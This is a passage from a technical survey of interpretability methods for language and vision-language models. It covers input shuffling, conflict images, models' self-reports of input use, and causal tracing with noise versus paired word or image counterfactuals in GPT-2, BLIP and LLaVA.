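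Shuffling the questions instead lowered LXMERT's accuracy to 27.4%. This doesn't show that the question matters more than the image, because the two scores aren't directly comparable. A new question usually has a different correct answer. If the original question was about the colour of a bus and the new one asks how many dogs there are, a model that counts the dogs correctly is still marked wrong.

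The Perceptual Score was most useful for exposing shortcuts. The CSS model had the best accuracy on VQA-CP, a dataset whose training and test questions have different common answers. On yes/no questions it scored 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with random ones, so the images made almost no difference. "Yes" was never the right answer to training questions beginning with "has", but it was usually right in the test set. CSS was trained on additional artificial examples that balanced the two answers, and it then answered "yes" to every test question beginning with "has". Gat and colleagues gave an older model the same balance of answers without altering any image or question. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%.

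They found another shortcut in SocialIQ, where a model judges whether a statement about the people in a video is true. Replacing the videos with random ones lowered the standard model's accuracy only from 64.8% to 63.8%. True statements tended to sound positive and false ones negative, so an off-the-shelf tool that detects positive or negative wording scored 66.7% from the statements alone, with no training on the task.

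How much a model relies on one input can also depend on the quality of another. Gat and colleagues tested a model that counts the people in a crowd from a picture and a sound recording. The normalised score for sound was 9% with high-quality pictures and 24% with low-quality ones.

A random donor may come from the same class as the original or from a different one. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that a clearer picture of the same kind of object can help the model, while a picture of something else usually hurts it. Averaging over donors can hide these opposite effects, so *SHAPE* measures them separately.

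### The problem of pregnant men

Statisticians object more generally that shuffling can create combinations of inputs that were absent from the training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that uses a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. The model's predictions for these records depend on how it extrapolates, so the importance score partly measures that extrapolation.

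They tested this on artificial data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were correlated with each other at 0.9. Shuffling should have ranked all five equally. With a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a small neural network, it ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When the features were independent, the ranking was correct. Linear regression gave the correct ranking with or without the correlation, because it extends the same straight line into regions with no data. The error therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

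Models that combine images with text usually meet both conditions. People ask about the colour of a bus when there is a bus in the picture, and a medical report normally describes the X-ray that comes with it. Some of the accuracy lost after shuffling may come from the mismatch itself, which would rarely occur in use.

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature only among examples with similar values of the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) raise the objection again in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose three more methods that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

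Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend testing models on unnatural combinations of inputs. They distinguish a property of the real object, such as whether a patient is pregnant, from the value fed into the algorithm. Sex and pregnancy are linked in real patients, but an experimenter can set the two inputs independently. Running the model on a "pregnant man" is then a legitimate intervention on the model, even though it describes no possible patient.

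Their example shows what can go wrong if the replacements preserve the correlation. Take two features that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with probability ½, and an algorithm that outputs the first and ignores the second. Suppose both are 1. Before we know either feature, the expected output is ½. If we learn only that the second feature is 1, the first must be 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1. If we already know the first feature, learning the second changes nothing. The Shapley value averages these two contributions, ½ and 0, and gives the second feature a credit of ¼ for an output it can't affect. If we instead draw the first feature independently of the second, the second feature correctly gets a credit of 0, but the calculation includes the pair (0, 1), which never occurs in the data.

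The two sides answer different questions. Unrestricted replacement tests whether this trained model depends on the value it receives. Retraining without a feature tests how much that feature helps predict the outcome, given the rest of the data. An auditor who suspects a classifier doesn't use its X-rays needs the first test, while a hospital deciding whether the X-rays are worth taking needs the second.

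Causal tracing is about the trained model, so Janzing and colleagues have the better argument here. But the size of an effect on unnatural inputs can still be a poor guide to its size on ordinary ones. A model might react strongly to an X-ray paired with another patient's report and hardly at all to the differences between X-rays that fit the report. Choosing donor images that fit the question or report would reduce this problem.

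### Images that contradict what the model knows

Conflict experiments use unusual inputs deliberately. For *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge. One shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and another shows a pencil outweighing a basketball on a pair of scales. The images cover setting, colour, number, size and weight, and some come from the dataset in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). Each image has a matching sentence that makes the same false claim.

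The experimenters asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. For the Eiffel Tower, the right answer is "desert" under the first instruction and "cityscape" under the second. The model's choice was whichever of these two answers it gave the higher probability. *Pair accuracy* is the share of examples on which the model chose correctly under both instructions. The experimenters tested six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters.

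The models chose the answer the image supported 45.7% of the time when told to consider only the image, and 31.1% of the time when told to ignore it. A written sentence influenced them much more than the image did when they were supposed to use the sentence (73.9%), and about as much when they weren't (30.5%).

Since there are only two possible choices, these averages and the pair accuracies also reveal how often the models changed their answer:

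| What the model received | Changed as instructed | Followed the image or sentence both times | Followed prior knowledge both times | Did the opposite both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, original models | 14.7% | 31.0% | 54.2% | 0.1% |
| Sentence, original models | 43.4% | 30.5% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Image, fine-tuned models | 52.7% | 9.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| Sentence, fine-tuned models | 86.3% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

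With images, the original models kept the same answer about 85% of the time regardless of the instruction. A test using only the first instruction would have shown them following the image in 45.7% of cases, but in two-thirds of those cases they also followed it when told not to.

The results varied greatly by attribute. Pair accuracy with images was 32.8% for colour and 20.8% for setting, but 2.8% for number and 0.5% for weight. The models relied more on the image than on prior knowledge for colour and size, but more on prior knowledge for the other three attributes. A single figure for how often models favour the image therefore depends heavily on which pictures are in the test.

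Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,136 training examples about setting only. Average pair accuracy rose from 14.7% to 52.7%, with large gains on colour as well, so the models had learned something more general than facts about settings. Accuracy on weight barely improved. In a separate experiment, they set the original models' internal state along one learned direction to a value for "use the image" or "use prior knowledge", without changing the models' parameters or giving an instruction. This gave a pair accuracy of 37.7%, compared with 5.9% for a random direction.

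Missing visual information doesn't seem to explain the failures. Li and colleagues trained an image generator on ordinary photographs to redraw a picture from a model's final internal states at the image tokens. They then used it on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, a test on which the three models they examined scored close to zero. The redrawn animals had the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases, so the information had reached the end of the network. However, a trained generator may be able to extract details that the model can't readily use.

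The comparison with sentences favours text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the sentence states the answer outright. A model shown the scales has to work out which object is heavier. A conflict also tests only which source the model follows when the two disagree, not which one it uses when they agree.

### Asking the model which input it used

It would be much easier to ask the model what it relied on. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) compared such reports with actual runs for ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model assigned genres to a film from its poster and a plot summary. Two mathematical tasks presented the same problem as text and as a picture, and a driving task divided six camera views into two groups of three.

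In one experiment, a model received a prompt with one of the two inputs left out entirely and was asked how it would answer if it had both. It was then given both. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answer changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, it never changed. The median rate of actual change was 70.1% on the film task, while the median predicted rate was below 10% on every task.

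The 70.1% is partly due to strict scoring, which counts adding a single genre as a change. The prompt may also have discouraged the models from predicting changes, because it included a hint that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on two of the models. Removing the hint raised the median predicted rate of change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all the new wordings, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 combinations and fell below it in 4.

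The models' reports about answers they had already given were also unreliable. When the models had both the poster and the summary, their reports implied that for 48.8% of films, the summary alone would have produced the same genres and the poster alone would not. Running the models on each input separately showed this for 25.5% of films. The reports implied that neither input alone would have produced the same genres for only 14.3% of films, but the separate runs showed this for 38%.

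Javadov and colleagues didn't include a run with neither input. As with the classifier, their three runs therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores both inputs from one for which either input is enough.

Yan and colleagues found similar problems when they asked models to cite the passages or seconds they had used. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave a valid citation in 82% of its answers about documents but in only 38% of those about audio. Of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example in the instructions. On audio, hiding the units that OmniTrace selected did 3.1 times as much damage as hiding an equal number of cited units. Asking for citations also changed the behaviour under study, lowering the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%. But on MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited passages and video seconds mattered more than OmniTrace's selections. Researchers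 can therefore use a model's citations to choose which inputs to test, but they still need to run the test.

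## Noise against word replacement in GPT-2

A blank or mismatched picture can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing information. The same problem arises with text, where an experimenter can either add noise to the important words or replace them with others. Researchers who patch vision-language models face a similar choice with images, but much of the evidence about it comes from GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

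### Two corruptions of one prompt

Patching GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" requires a corrupted run in which the model no longer answers "Paris". Symmetric token replacement creates this run by replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", which changes the correct answer to "Rome".

Noise corruption keeps the words but adds a random number to every entry in the embeddings of the landmark's name. These numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.

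After a replacement, the natural measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Noise doesn't provide a second answer to compare against, so when Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, they used the answer from the replacement for both.

The amount of noise matters too. The setting of three standard deviations comes from Meng and colleagues, who could hardly trace anything with one standard deviation because the total effect was so small. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had rarely used noise recently, especially because it sometimes fails to remove the answer.

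### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

The noise experiments had pointed to the internal states at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15. Those states combine the outputs of attention and the MLPs, so Meng and colleagues also restored each kind of output separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the right answer's probability, and restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

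They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They used this idea to build Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by altering the weights of a single MLP.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the result depended on noise. They made 145 pairs of factual prompts, with the same number of tokens in both prompts of a pair, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served in turn as the clean one. They restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs at the last token of the name.

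When five layers were restored at a time, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but a hardly noticeable one with replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

Restoring several layers together also made the peak higher. With noise, the peaks for groups of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of their single-layer effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, neither noise nor word replacement produced a strong peak in the middle layers.

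Some of the gap between noise and replacement may arise because noise can remove more information. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous buildings in cities, so swapping them preserves that information. Noise can remove it along with the building's identity, and restoring an MLP's output could then recover both at once. A higher peak under noise isn't necessarily an error, and Zhang and Nanda explicitly decline to call the noise results illusory or overly inflated.

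They also found the opposite difference in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to solve, and corrupted the two numbers in the third either with noise or by replacing them with other random numbers. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave the sharper peak in the MLPs, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. So no standard correction can convert a noise result into a replacement result.

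Later work found problems with the account of factual recall even when the corruption was noise. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that many facts showed no clear division between an early stage in the MLPs and a late stage in attention. The division also disappeared for grammatical choices, such as the right form of a verb. Meng and colleagues had already reported individual exceptions. For example, when GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered but the state at "Electric" did not.

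Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME changes a fact or only a particular sequence of words. They edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still described Ottawa as the capital when a prompt began with Ottawa. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". These failures count against the idea that the edited MLP stores the fact itself. They are weaker evidence against the tracing result, because an MLP could help recall a fact without being the only place that stores it.

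### A mechanism that noise disrupts

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, so it is hard to say which corruption gives more accurate results. A simpler task is a better test. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

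Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the *name movers* away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. Two *negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

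Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 such sentences. In the replacement version, they changed it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. In the noise version, they added noise to the embedding of the second "John".

A head divides a total attention of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 to the right name. Replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Under noise, the name movers gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John".

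This split alone doesn't show that noise broke the mechanism, because even a working mechanism would show little preference between the names if the model couldn't detect which one was repeated. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. After word replacement, this fully restored the answer, with a normalised logit difference of 1.04 (where 1 is complete recovery). After noise, the figure was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention didn't return to its normal pattern.

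If noise had only removed the signal about the repeated name, restoring that signal should have worked in both cases. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also causes other corrupted information to reach the name movers, but they call their evidence tentative.

Head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0, counting from zero) normally helps the model by detecting the repeated name. In the noise experiment, restoring its clean output seemed to make the model worse, which did not happen with word replacement. This head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared.

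Noise also gave unreliable results on another task. GPT-2 small received prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 45. When Zhang and Nanda replaced 45 with 01, five heads appeared helpful as measured by logit difference. Earlier work with more precise methods had already identified four of them. With noise, only two of those four appeared helpful, along with three other heads, and three more appeared harmful.

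### Which word to replace

Even a realistic replacement can miss important components, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. The sentence about Mary and John allows several replacements, and Heimersheim and Nanda list what each type can reveal. Three examples are:

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The right name and its position |
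| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The right name, but not its position |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | No single answer | Whether any name is repeated |

Zhang and Nanda repeated their experiment, this time leaving the second "John" unchanged and corrupting "Mary" and the first "John", either with noise or by substituting two unrelated names. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the negative name movers are 10.7 and 11.10.

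| Corrupted words | Corruption | Measure | Heads that seem helpful | Heads that seem harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
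| "Mary" and first "John" | Replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and first "John" | Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and first "John" | Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| "Mary" and first "John" | Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. Corrupting the other two names usually revealed all three name movers, but none of the heads that detect the repetition or pass that signal on. An experimenter who tried only one of these corruptions would have missed a large part of the mechanism.

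When the measure was logit difference, noise and replacement found almost the same heads. They differed only on head 3.0, a duplicate-token head that noise detected and replacement missed, perhaps because both prompts repeat a name. The choice of words mattered more for finding heads in this task than the choice between noise and replacement. The advantage of replacement was clearer when Zhang and Nanda looked at how the heads behaved.

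### Why probability can miss harmful heads

The table also shows that some of the negative name movers went undetected when the effect was measured in probability. After "Mary" replaced the second "John", the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head's clean output should lower that probability, but it can't fall by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022.

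Noise on the second "John" left the right answer with a probability of 0.13, which gave harmful heads more room to lower it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they could not detect either negative name mover by measuring probability. Logit difference could still show harmful effects because it has no lower limit.

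The measure also affects the conclusions about factual recall. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs at the last token of the subject's name and compared the total with that for the middle tokens of the name:

| Corruption | Ratio of last token to middle tokens, by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect on probability, a combination that favours the last token. With noise and logit difference as the measure instead, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The claim that recall happens mainly at the last token therefore depends partly on the measure.

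In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda also tried a measure from earlier work that divides the improvement by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. Replacement often made that probability tiny, so dividing by it exaggerated the differences between layers and produced an extremely pronounced peak.

### What replacement requires

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, but it takes more preparation than noise. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each saved state has a matching position. In their addition and subtraction experiments, Zhang and Nanda used only numbers up to 250 because the tokenizer splits large numbers into several tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged prompts, limits patching to replaced and misspelled words because dropping or adding words changes the length.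 It also excludes remaining pairs of unequal length.

The replacement word has to make sense in the sentence, and the experimenter has to know how it should change the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters. It replaces "apple" with "ada" in the prompt "The number of a's in apple is", which changes the correct answer from 1 to 2.

The rival answer can be any of several words. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines how models choose rhymes, using pairs of words with similar meanings but different sounds. One prompt has a character walking home "into the dark", and the other has her walking "into the night". When the model received the "dark" prompt with an internal state patched in from the "night" prompt, it ended the next line with "light". If the experimenters had used noise instead of a second prompt, they would have had no particular rhyme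 to look for.

In the Qwen3 models, the peak effect of patching the rhyme word rose from 0.48 with 4 billion parameters to 0.74 with 32 billion. It was weak in the two smaller models. These results come from only five word pairs.

If there is no good substitute, an experimenter can use common words unrelated to the answer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with noise on Gaperon-8B, which its developers trained to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase with noise, and then with random common words such as "the" and "of".

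In 6 of 10 test cases, noise made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense. Noise and replacement with common words were then compared by restoring the clean state at the last position of the prompt and measuring how much of the preference for French returned. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery under the two methods differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

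They attribute this to attention heads in the next few layers, which still read from the other positions in the phrase. Noise fills those positions with meaningless input, which prevents the restored state from having its usual effect. Kulumba and colleagues say that noise inflates estimates for early layers, but in their own figures for layer 3, noise made the early state look almost useless.

### Fixed counterfactuals and newer noise experiments

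Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark of fixed counterfactual inputs that research groups use to compare patching methods. It covers the task with Mary and John, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. They prefer realistic counterfactuals to noise or constants because patching with them gives each component a value that some input would actually produce.

Part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the counterfactual run. The score is

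f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component takes its counterfactual value. This is the recovery score for a whole circuit. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can score more than 1.

Mueller and colleagues therefore report two results, each combining circuits of many sizes. One rewards high values of f and suits finding helpful components. The other measures the distance between f and 1, so it penalises circuits that perform either better or worse than the model.

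They tested a fast approximation of patching on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task. Circuits it found using counterfactual inputs had an average distance of 0.03 from the model's behaviour. The distance was 0.29 with average activations instead, and 0.75 for random circuits. But this comparison favours counterfactual inputs, because the benchmark also uses them to calculate the score. When Mueller and colleagues ran another test on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, average activations identified the right connections slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73.

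The benchmark's 2025 shared task used the same counterfactuals. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports distances as low as 0.02 for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. One method that reached 0.02 had a distance of 0.57 on the same task with Qwen-2.5, so a good result on GPT-2 doesn't guarantee one on other models.

Some researchers still use noise. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) applied it to two models that divide each MLP layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. They added noise of three standard deviations to the subject's name but measured the result with a logit difference. Their dataset provides a wrong answer for every fact, such as "Milan" for the location of Virginia State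 Route 33, so they didn't need a second prompt of equal length.

In Qwen3-30B, restoring the output of layer 44 at the end of the prompt raised the logit difference by an average of 0.90. Restoring only one expert's contribution raised it by 0.46. When Lu and colleagues took that expert's contribution from a different fact, the effect was −0.03, so the improvement depended on the content and not just on removing a noisy state. Noise had lowered the logit difference by about 5.7, so restoring the expert's contribution reversed only a small part of the drop.

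They checked the result at four noise levels:

| Noise, in standard deviations | Drop in logit difference | Recovery from restoring the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 |

The result barely changes between two and four standard deviations, so it probably doesn't depend on one particular setting. But this check can't rule out a distortion common to all four noise levels, such as the disruption that Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small. Testing for that would require at least some matched prompts that swap in another subject instead of adding noise.

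## Noise against paired images in BLIP and LLaVA

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted the experiment of Meng and colleagues, who had traced GPT-2 with noise, to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They also released the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. BLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 577 embeddings that represent small patches of it. A question encoder with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, then processes the question. In each layer, *cross-attention* heads move information from the patches to the words. An answer decoder, also with 12 layers, produces the answer.

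### Noise on 577 patches

Palit and colleagues used questions about colour, such as the colour of a cow, because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly. It scored 26% on questions about location and 3% on counting. The counting score is misleadingly low because BLIP tended to write numbers as digits, while the dataset expected words.

Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings, but Palit and colleagues multiplied all 577 patch embeddings by noise, which they drew for each picture from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν. They then restored one clean state at a time and calculated the usual recovery score, using the probability of the right answer instead of a logit difference.

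To choose ν, they averaged this score over all layers and tokens for 200 pictures, at strengths from 0.1 to 30. The average fell as the noise grew, and was negative at a few strengths. They chose ν = 5 because very weak noise would make patching trivial and very strong noise would make recovery impossible. At that setting, about 42% of the draws are negative, so they reverse the sign of whatever they multiply, and 84% are larger than 1 in absolute value. An ordinary photograph probably never produces the resulting embeddings. They also chose ν by how well patching worked rather than by how much of the answer the noise removed, so another strength might have made other layers stand out.

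Only layer 11 had a large effect in the question encoder, while layers 9 to 11 had the clearest effect in the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the picture and the question separately until the final layers, or that the final layers may override the earlier ones, which could still have a weak influence.

BLIP's design may also explain part of the result. The decoder reads only the output of the question encoder's last layer, so a clean state restored there reaches it directly. A clean state restored at layer 3 must pass through eight more layers, each of which reads the noisy picture again.

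### Swapping a puppy for a goat

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, including Palit, 2024; conference version 2025) replaces noise with a second photograph. Its method, NOTICE, uses *semantic image pairs*, two pictures whose labels differ in one attribute, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The pictures come from three datasets: SVO-Probes, which varies the subject, verb or object of a scene; MIT-States, which varies the state of an object (such as a modern or an ancient building); and a dataset of facial expressions. Each question offers two options, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

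In separate runs, they kept the picture but replaced both options with wrong ones of the same token length from another question. To invent an example, a question about a puppy and a goat might offer "car" and "tree" instead. Unlike the changed Eiffel Tower prompts, which had their own right answers, these prompts no longer contain the right answer, and restoring an early state at its position more or less puts the word back. That may partly explain why changing the options pointed to earlier layers than changing the image did.

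Golovanevsky and colleagues compared image pairs with noise by running both methods on BLIP with SVO-Probes. They restored the outputs of the MLPs, self-attention and cross-attention separately at the words of the question. Restoring the MLPs had a noticeable effect only at the end of the question encoder with noise, but also in the middle layers with paired images. Restoring self-attention had its largest effect at the right answer's token with paired images, but not with noise. Both methods used the same dataset, so a difference between datasets can't explain these results.

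### Heads in BLIP and LLaVA

Golovanevsky and colleagues also patched individual attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA places the image tokens and the words in one sequence and uses self-attention, rather than cross-attention, to move information between them. The researchers called a head universal if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations above average on all three datasets.

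| Model | Important only when the image changed | Important for both changes | Important only when the options changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA | 12 heads | 6 or 7 heads (the paper gives both numbers) | 22.16, 29.19 |

BLIP has 144 cross-attention heads in its question encoder and LLaVA has 1,024 self-attention heads, so a threshold of two standard deviations will flag a few heads in almost any experiment. The agreement across three datasets is better evidence than any single result.

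To work out what the heads do, Golovanevsky and colleagues looked at which image patches each one attends to. In BLIP, head 3.0 links a word to the part of the picture that shows it. For words like "angry", it attends to the mouth. Head 5.3 mostly attends away from the object. Head 0.11 moves attention away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive a lot of it. In LLaVA, all the heads that were important for both changes also moved attention away from such patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded that cross-attention heads connect words to regions of the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads don't.

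The evidence for LLaVA is too thin for that. They looked at the attention patterns of the heads that were important for both changes, but the 12 heads that were important only for the image seem a more obvious place to find links between words and objects. In BLIP they restored the right answer's token. In LLaVA this had almost no effect (an average of at most 0.016), so they instead restored the marker at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, and some heads there had an effect of 0.4. Some of the apparent difference between the architectures may come from patching different positions.

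BLIP's heads had effects of up to 20% when the image changed and 6% when the options changed. Golovanevsky and colleagues took this as a sign that BLIP relies more on the image. But replacing an image of a puppy with one of a goat and replacing both answer options don't remove equal amounts of information, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In LLaVA, the effects were about the same size for both changes.

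### How good is the evidence for paired images?

Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that the results from image pairs are more trustworthy partly because earlier research also found that the middle layers matter. This is weak support because one of the main studies they cite, the GPT-2 XL experiment by Meng and colleagues, itself used noise, and its peak in the middle layers almost disappeared with word replacement. If image pairs are the visual equivalent of word replacement, the GPT-2 results give no reason to expect them to show an effect in the middle layers that noise misses.

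Causal tracing with noise can also find strong effects in the middle layers of a vision-language model. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a particular object was in a photograph. Using 500 images, they added noise to the whole photograph and restored one component at a time. Attention in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token, and this token's attention to the object rose sharply around layer 15.

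It may matter where the noise is added. Li and colleagues added it to the photograph, before the vision encoder processed it. Palit and colleagues distorted the encoder's output, which may have produced embeddings that no picture could produce. The two studies also used different models and patched different components, so testing this explanation would require applying both kinds of noise to the same model.

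Image pairs also have a problem, because two real photographs of a puppy and a goat differ in the grass, the light and the pose as well as the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues reply that image encoders recognise objects well against different backgrounds. But a model that can recognise a goat against any background may still use a hillside as a clue, and restoring the clean states would then restore that clue along with the goat.

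They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to edit one part of a photograph, such as replacing the sand under a seated man with a chair. Editing preserves more of the original, but it sometimes added extra fingers to a hand, and it worked better for simple words like "grass" than for "meadow". Patching gave much the same results with edited images as with real pairs. This is better evidence than the agreement with GPT-2, because the two kinds of pairs have different flaws. The backgrounds of real photographs are uncontrolled, and editing introduces artefacts.

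The results apply only to questions that the models answered correctly. BLIP answered only 16.1% of SVO-Probes questions correctly, compared with 44.6% for MIT-States and 66.1% for faces. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the scoring, which required the exact word form and capitalisation, probably caused much of the low accuracy. Salazar and colleagues add that listing the options in the prompt can change the route that information about an object takes to the answer.

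### Editing only what the question asks about

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) object in *V-SEAM* that image pairs like those in NOTICE can change the background or the main object by accident. They therefore edited only the part of the picture that the question was about. If the question was whether an object was red, they used a language model to suggest another colour, such as green, a segmentation tool to outline the object, and an editing tool to change only that region. They checked the edits by hand and discarded the roughly 10% that had failed or had affected something else.

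The experiment patched LLaVA and InstructBLIP using questions about objects, attributes and relations. The models connected words with information about objects in roughly layers 5 to 10, and with information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. A donor that changes an object and its colour together could therefore mix effects from different layers. The experiment included only questions that the model got right on the original picture and wrong on the edited one. This guarantees an effect to trace but leaves out every question on which the model ignored the edit.

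Wang and colleagues also looked for helpful and harmful attention heads by running the model on the original pictures and replacing each head's output with the average of the others in its layer. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. They measured this improvement on the same questions they used to choose the heads. On a separate benchmark, the same changes raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, which is a fairer estimate. The improvement supports their choice of heads, but it doesn't test the findings about layers, because they chose the heads without using the edited images.

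The editing tool can also influence the results, because it fills the edited region with whatever its training makes likely. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) used edited scenes to compare how people and 19 models describe pictures. The researchers repeated the whole evaluation with images from a different type of editing tool, and the gap between people and models remained. The same check would suit patching experiments.

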